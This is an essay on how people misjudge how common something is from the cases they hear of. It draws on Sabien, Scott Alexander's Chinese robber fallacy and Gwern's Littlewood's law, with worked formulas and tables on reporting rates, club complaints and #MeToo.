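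People can underestimate how common a secret is when nobody has told them about it. A colleague of Sabien's, whom people often confided in, insisted that well under one person in 1,000 had a certain secret (the essay does not identify it), because nobody had ever confessed to it. Sabien had estimated around 0.5 to 5 percent using eight rough methods. Several people had also told Sabien that they had this secret, and more than one of them was close to the colleague.

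If nobody has told you they have a particular secret, that is stronger evidence that the secret is rare when p, here the chance that someone with the secret would tell you, is higher. Suppose you know 150 people, and either 2 percent or 0.1 percent of people have the secret.

| Chance that someone with the secret tells you | Chance of hearing nothing if it affects 2% | Chance of hearing nothing if it affects 0.1% |
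|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 99% |
| 50% | 22% | 93% |

If the two possibilities start out equally likely, hearing nothing lowers the probability of the higher figure to 46 percent for a listener who hears 5 percent of such secrets, and to 19 percent for one who hears half. The colleague's reasoning would have been sound for a listener with a high p. But the colleague wrongly assumed that a p measured on other secrets applied to this one, when friends were evidently choosing to tell somebody else.

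Sabien adds that visible cases tend to be unusually extreme, because people with milder cases can hide them. Someone whose idea of autism came from the 1988 film Rain Man would not have recognised most autistic people. Visible cases are therefore a poor guide to the typical case as well as the total.

The rule doesn't show how much more common something is than it looks, and something 100 times more common than it looks can still be very rare. When a taboo weakens, some of the rise that follows may also be real growth, as Sabien accepts in the case of behaviour. "Than it seems" is also vague, because people who have met few examples can still guess high when a pollster asks for a number. In the YouGov survey, the median guess for the share of gay and lesbian people was 24 percent, eight times the measured 3 percent, even though people have long had reason to hide being gay.

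### A large enough world has examples of everything

Scott Alexander's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) argues that many true examples don't show that something is common. Alexander calls this mistake the "Chinese robber fallacy", a term from Alyssa Vance. China has more than a billion people, so if one in 1,000 is a robber, someone who wants to portray the Chinese as robbers can give a million true examples. Reciting them at one every ten seconds for 12 hours a day would take nearly eight months (Alexander says four), but it wouldn't show that Chinese people rob more than anyone else.

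The essay opens with a long list of real crimes and scandals involving cardiologists, including fraud, sexual harassment and a murder plot. Alexander then admits he chose cardiologists almost at random, after one was rude on the telephone. The list doesn't show how many cardiologists there are or how often other doctors do the same things.

Gwern's *Littlewood’s Law and the Global Media* applies the argument to the whole world. It quotes the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, who calculated that a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day will happen 250 times a day in a country of 250 million people, and close to 100,000 times a year. A worldwide press can fill every page with such coincidences while reporting each one accurately.

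Ten stories of bad behaviour may reveal something about a village of 100 people, but Gwern argues that ten stories from a world of 10 billion reveal essentially nothing about people in general. Several similar incidents may also have a single unusual cause. In early 2017, many people blamed threats against Jewish institutions in the United States on a wave of antisemitism among Donald Trump's supporters, but investigators traced dozens of the threats to one person in Israel. Assuming a different culprit for each threat would have greatly overstated the number of people involved.

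### Two different searches

These arguments seem to give opposite advice, but they concern different parts of the same calculation:

estimated share of people = cases heard of / (people searched × p)

Sabien warns that p is smaller than people assume, which makes the share larger. Slate Star Codex and Gwern warn that the number of people searched is larger than readers assume, which makes the share smaller. The table applies the formula to two invented searches.

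| | One person's acquaintances | World news |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 150 | 8 billion |
| Chance of hearing about each case, p | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cases heard of | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 100,000 |
| Estimated share of people | 13% | 1 in 80,000 |

Journalists miss a far larger proportion of cases than the friend does, yet the thing they report is about 10,000 times rarer. If 1 percent of people were involved and there were only ten news stories, journalists would have to be missing all but one case in eight million.

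The estimate from acquaintances is very rough because it depends on one confession. With p known and the 1/N prior, the 95 percent interval runs from 1 to 72 of the 150 people. The news estimate is rough because nobody knows p for most kinds of story. In the Oregon newspaper, p ranged from 79 percent for tornado deaths to about one in 8,000 for diseases.

A reader therefore needs both numbers, as Alexander's example of police brutality shows. If one incident is reported each week and another 50 go unreported for each one reported, there are about 2,650 incidents a year. That is 2.7 for every 100 officers if the country has 100,000 officers, but 0.5 if it has 500,000. Alexander declines to give the real number of officers and tells readers to look it up. The guess of 50 unreported incidents matters just as much, but readers can't look that up. If the true figure were 500, the rate would be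 about ten times as high.

Gwern is right that we can learn very little about a typical person from ten extreme stories. But ten confirmed cases still set a minimum for the total and prove that the thing can happen. In the table, they also correspond to 100,000 people, who may need help even if they are a small share of humanity.

Comparisons can sometimes avoid the need for p. If journalists are equally keen to report crimes by cardiologists and skin specialists, the number of stories per doctor shows which group offends more often, even if most crimes go unreported. Trends in deaths can help too, as they did with thyroid cancer in South Korea. In 2015, 58 percent of likely US voters told pollsters there was a war on police, but according to figures Slate Star Codex quotes, the year was on track to have fewer officers shot dead than any since 1887 except 2013. Hardly any such deaths go unrecorded,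 so the yearly totals were much better evidence than the headlines.

### When each witness sees one incident

Acquaintances can also miss a pattern because each sees too little of it. Suppose a club has 1,000 members, and each deals with 50 others. Most members are rude to 1 percent of the people they deal with, but 20 habitually rude members are rude to 10 percent.

A member who has one bad experience with somebody should usually excuse it. Before the incident, the chance that this person was one of the habitual offenders was 2 percent. Afterwards it is

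(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 17 percent

An ordinary bad day is still much more likely. But if every witness reasons this way and says nothing, a habitual offender can mistreat five people who each correctly conclude that it was probably a bad day.

Suppose the club's secretary asks everyone about every member they have dealt with. The number of complaints separates the two groups much better than any one witness's account can.

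| Complaints about a member | Habitual offenders, out of 20 | Other members, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 18 | 14 |
| Five or more | 11 | Fewer than 1 |

A member with exactly five complaints has a 97 percent chance of being a habitual offender. The secretary could work this out without better judgment from the witnesses, who only had to report incidents they were right to excuse.

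The second column also shows why the secretary should be careful. A threshold of three complaints flags 32 members, but 14 of them only had a few bad days. In a club of 1,000, some members will be that unlucky by chance. Anyone who saw only the complaints, and didn't know the club's size, would find those 14 very suspicious.

The number of complaints also depends on how many people each member meets. An ordinary member who deals with 500 people at the front desk would collect five complaints on average. The secretary should compare complaints per person met, and check whether several complaints describe the same argument. If witnesses report only half of what they see, habitual offenders will average 2.5 complaints instead of five, and a threshold of five will miss most of them.

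Public disclosure can show people that a problem is more common than they thought, without anyone organising it. Sabien begins with October 2017, when the hashtag #MeToo led many women to describe sexual assaults at the same time. Men who had heard of few cases, or none, learned that many women they knew had been assaulted. Sabien believes that most American men would have given a much higher estimate of the share of women assaulted in November than in September, but has no before-and-after survey to prove it. The posts alone could not provide the correct share, since women who had not been assaulted had nothing to post and many who had been assaulted still said nothing. Finding it would require asking a random sample of women the same question.
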